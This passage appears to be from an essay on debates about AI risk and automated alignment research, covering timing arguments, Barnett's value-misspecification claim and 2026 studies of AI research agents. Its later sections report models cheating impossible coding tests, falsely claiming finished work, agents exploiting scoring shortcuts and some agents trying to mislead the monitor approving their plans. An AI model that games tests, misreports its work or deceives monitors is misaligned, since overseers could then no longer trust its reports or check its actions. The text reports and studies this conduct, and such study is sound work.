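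In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) questioned another common argument for urgency, that a high risk of extinction makes it overwhelmingly important to reduce the risk. He argued that pessimism tends to weaken that case. For example, if every century brings a 20 per cent chance of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all the danger from this century raises that to five. If the chance is only 1 per cent a century, removing this century's danger raises the expected number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century either way, because the later dangers remain.

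Preventing a disaster now is worth far more if the danger then falls permanently. Bostrom assumed something like this in his case for superintelligence, since he expected a safe superintelligence to protect people from other technologies. Anyone who relies on that assumption needs reasons for it as well as reasons to fear superintelligence.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In a 2015 interview published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. He saw nothing productive to do about it yet because he thought it might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He said human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports him making the same comparison two years later.

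Ng added in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a short answer to a reader's question, that such fears were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". He thought they should worry about people losing their jobs to machines. This is a reasonable objection to a large government programme, but a few dozen philosophers take little away from help for unemployed workers. Fortune (2016) also quotes Ng as having no objection to committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to sit on one, and Good had asked for little more than such committees.

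In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell rejected Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars and said AI researchers were more like people planning to move humanity there without asking what anyone would breathe. Russell's comparison fits better because companies were deliberately trying to build general AI, whereas overpopulation is not a goal anyone pursues. But it doesn't show that early work can succeed, because people who knew nothing about Mars could worry about the air for years without learning how to produce any.

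The stronger evidence against Ng is that researchers soon found work to do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out the year after his interview and described problems that they could study on existing machines. His forecast may yet prove right about superintelligence, which nobody has built. But in 2015 he saw no realistic path from existing AI to machines that could threaten people, and eleven years later AI systems were doing some of the research meant to prevent such a threat.

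Technical knowledge alone can't settle such disputes about timing. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology changes and how far ahead anyone should try to predict. Long before computers existed, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal mining and confidently predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

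### How much an early start is worth

Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for that uncertainty. Even a rough probability lets them compare starting dates.

The following calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. In 1997 Bostrom thought superintelligence was more than 50 per cent likely within 40 years. Take this as exactly 50 per cent and suppose that the chance is the same every year, which makes it about 1.7 per cent. The probability that superintelligence has not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/40). For a research programme that needs 15 years, the chance of finishing first is:

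- 2^(−15/40), or about 77 per cent, if it begins in 1997
- 2^(−35/40), or about 55 per cent, if it begins in 2017

So the early start adds about 22 percentage points. Both figures are estimates from the standpoint of 1997. Someone who reached 2017 without seeing superintelligence would again give a new programme a 77 per cent chance, because on these assumptions the chance of superintelligence arriving in the next 15 years is always the same. Waiting lowers the chance of success only because superintelligence might arrive during the 20 years of delay.

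The calculation also assumes that the programme takes 15 years whenever it begins. If better tools and more people cut that to three years by 2017, the later programme would have a 67 per cent chance of finishing in time, and most of the advantage of starting early would disappear.

More seriously, the result doesn't account for whether the work is useful. A programme can finish on time but solve a problem for the wrong kind of machine. Suppose work begun in 1997 has a 20 per cent chance of applying to the system people eventually build, and work begun in 2017 has a 60 per cent chance because researchers know more about what is coming. The chance of finishing in time with something useful is then about 15 per cent for the early programme and 33 per cent for the late one. The early programme is the better choice only if its work is at least 71 per cent as likely to apply as the late programme's.

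A 15-year programme begun in 1997 would have ended in 2012, five years before researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models.

### Goals written by designers and goals learned from text

Early authors mostly imagined that designers would write a machine's goal into its program, as Bostrom's programmer tried to do with happiness. Good's neural network and Yudkowsky's AI that learned from pictures of smiles were partial exceptions.

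Today's language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. By the time developers train them on feedback, the models have already learned a lot about what people value.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that this had made one part of the problem easier than Yudkowsky's institute had expected. That part was producing a function that people could use to evaluate how good or bad an outcome is. He distinguished this from an AI merely understanding human values, since an AI could understand them perfectly without revealing what it knew. His evidence was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that year.

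The institute's writers had often described how hard it would be to specify what people want. In a story by Yudkowsky, a man asks a genie to get his mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In both stories, the instruction leaves out most of what the person wants. GPT-4, however, usually did what its users meant, and when asked whether an outcome was good, it gave answers about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that the institute should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

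Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was giving it the right preferences, which were a very small target because human values are complicated. Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people. Much of the following discussion was about what Yudkowsky had meant years earlier.

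The more useful exchange was about whether a model's moral knowledge helps anyone control a stronger machine. A sceptic pointed out that a designer could also tell a superintelligence to ring a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That short instruction doesn't solve the problem, because the machine must still be motivated to follow the advice. Others replied that a person on the telephone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas designers could build a language model into the machine's thinking. Doing so would avoid those practical problems, but designers would still have to make the machine act on the model's answers.

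Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought current models did care about people's preferences to some extent. His main concern was whether a powerful AI would keep caring in new situations or when it pursued its goals much harder. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without extra filters, make models that users could not trick into breaking their rules.

One participant argued that the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had made alignment harder overall because nobody can easily see how such a network reaches its decisions.

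A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He said that people who wrote about AI safety around 2015 had commonly expected a general AI to follow a badly worded goal to its literal extreme, and that language models usually don't. This fairly describes how the models handle ordinary requests. It makes early work on writing goals by hand less valuable, but it is still just as useful to ask whether a machine will keep a goal, or whether it behaves well only while people can check.

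A model's moral judgements also reflect the people whose writing it was trained on. A model trained on everything printed by 1800 could have ruled out throwing someone's mother out of a window and still reproduced the moral outlook that Yudkowsky did not want anyone to make permanent. Barnett regarded Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an ideal, not a minimum for human survival, so his argument does not settle which values should last.

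Recent tests give some support to both sides. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that AI companies published about their own models. Given impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 per cent of samples.

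These models can presumably tell that a programmer wants working code and an honest report, so their failures are not much like the broom's in *Fantasia*. They look more like what Yudkowsky's side warned about, a system that knows what people want and does something else. But the figures come from unusually hard tasks and do not show that either model has a lasting goal it would protect. A model could cheat because its training rewarded passing tests, and stop once developers changed the reward. To show that a model has a stable goal, researchers would need to see it pursue the same end in many different settings, including when doing so brought no reward.

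### AI systems that do alignment research

Researchers can now partly test Good's 1982 idea of building the machine first and letting it solve the hard problems. Companies use AI systems as research assistants, and Anthropic has tested whether these systems can work on alignment with little help.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the first of two studies, and Anthropic announced it in April 2026. The researchers had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The task imitates the position of people supervising a machine cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five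 days, at a cost of about $18,000.

When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger model in Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found shortcuts. On mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was often correct, so the agents could score well by choosing it without using the weak teacher.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery of the user, invented facts and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small model. They worked like this:

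1. Other agents wrote a survey of earlier research, which all five could read.
2. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An automated monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it.

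The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model began at 40 per cent on a test and rose to 70, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root. A zero on any test made the combined score zero, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

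The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap (for flattery) to 96 per cent (for exploiting badly chosen rewards). For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try repeatedly, and their reported score was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best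 method in the main run closed 82 per cent. But that method scored only about a fifth higher than the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to what Good had in mind, although the weaker model did the work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, this had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 chose its examples using the same kind of test that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks.

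A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might succeed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the report, drops "reliably" from the title and says that the methods "largely" preserve the models' abilities.

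The agents depended on earlier human work. On flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals used a technique that people had already published. Without the survey of earlier studies, the agents closed 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29 per cent, although this was a single trial. People had also identified the ten faults and designed ways to measure them. When agents tried to improve results on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, so they needed several good measures of the same fault. This is some of the best evidence that work done beforehand can help, but most of it concerns language models that already existed.

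Early work also shows where delegating alignment research to AI is likely to fail. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that much of this research has no clear test of success and that people often judge it badly. An AI trained to produce research that reviewers approve of will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. But if the error is a false conclusion that a powerful machine is safe, people may discover it only after they have released the machine.

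Someone must also decide how much the results prove together. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of four safety tests. If the tests fail independently, its chance of passing all four is one in 10,000. If they share a flaw, so that a model that passes one passes them all, the chance is one in ten. Tests designed by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share a flaw. People who misjudge the combined results could make a disastrous decision even if every individual result was correct.

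Researchers have already met milder versions of these problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled output that often left researchers with the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly and often improved a score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

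People could use AI to reduce this difficulty. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests having automated researchers run experiments to improve the methods for checking later, harder work. That could help with questions such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, because researchers can build models that hide theirs and see which methods catch them. It would help much less with deciding what a superintelligence should value. Nobody can build a test set of correct answers about how much animals should count, and an AI trained on people's approval of its moral arguments would learn which arguments people find convincing, whether or not they are sound.
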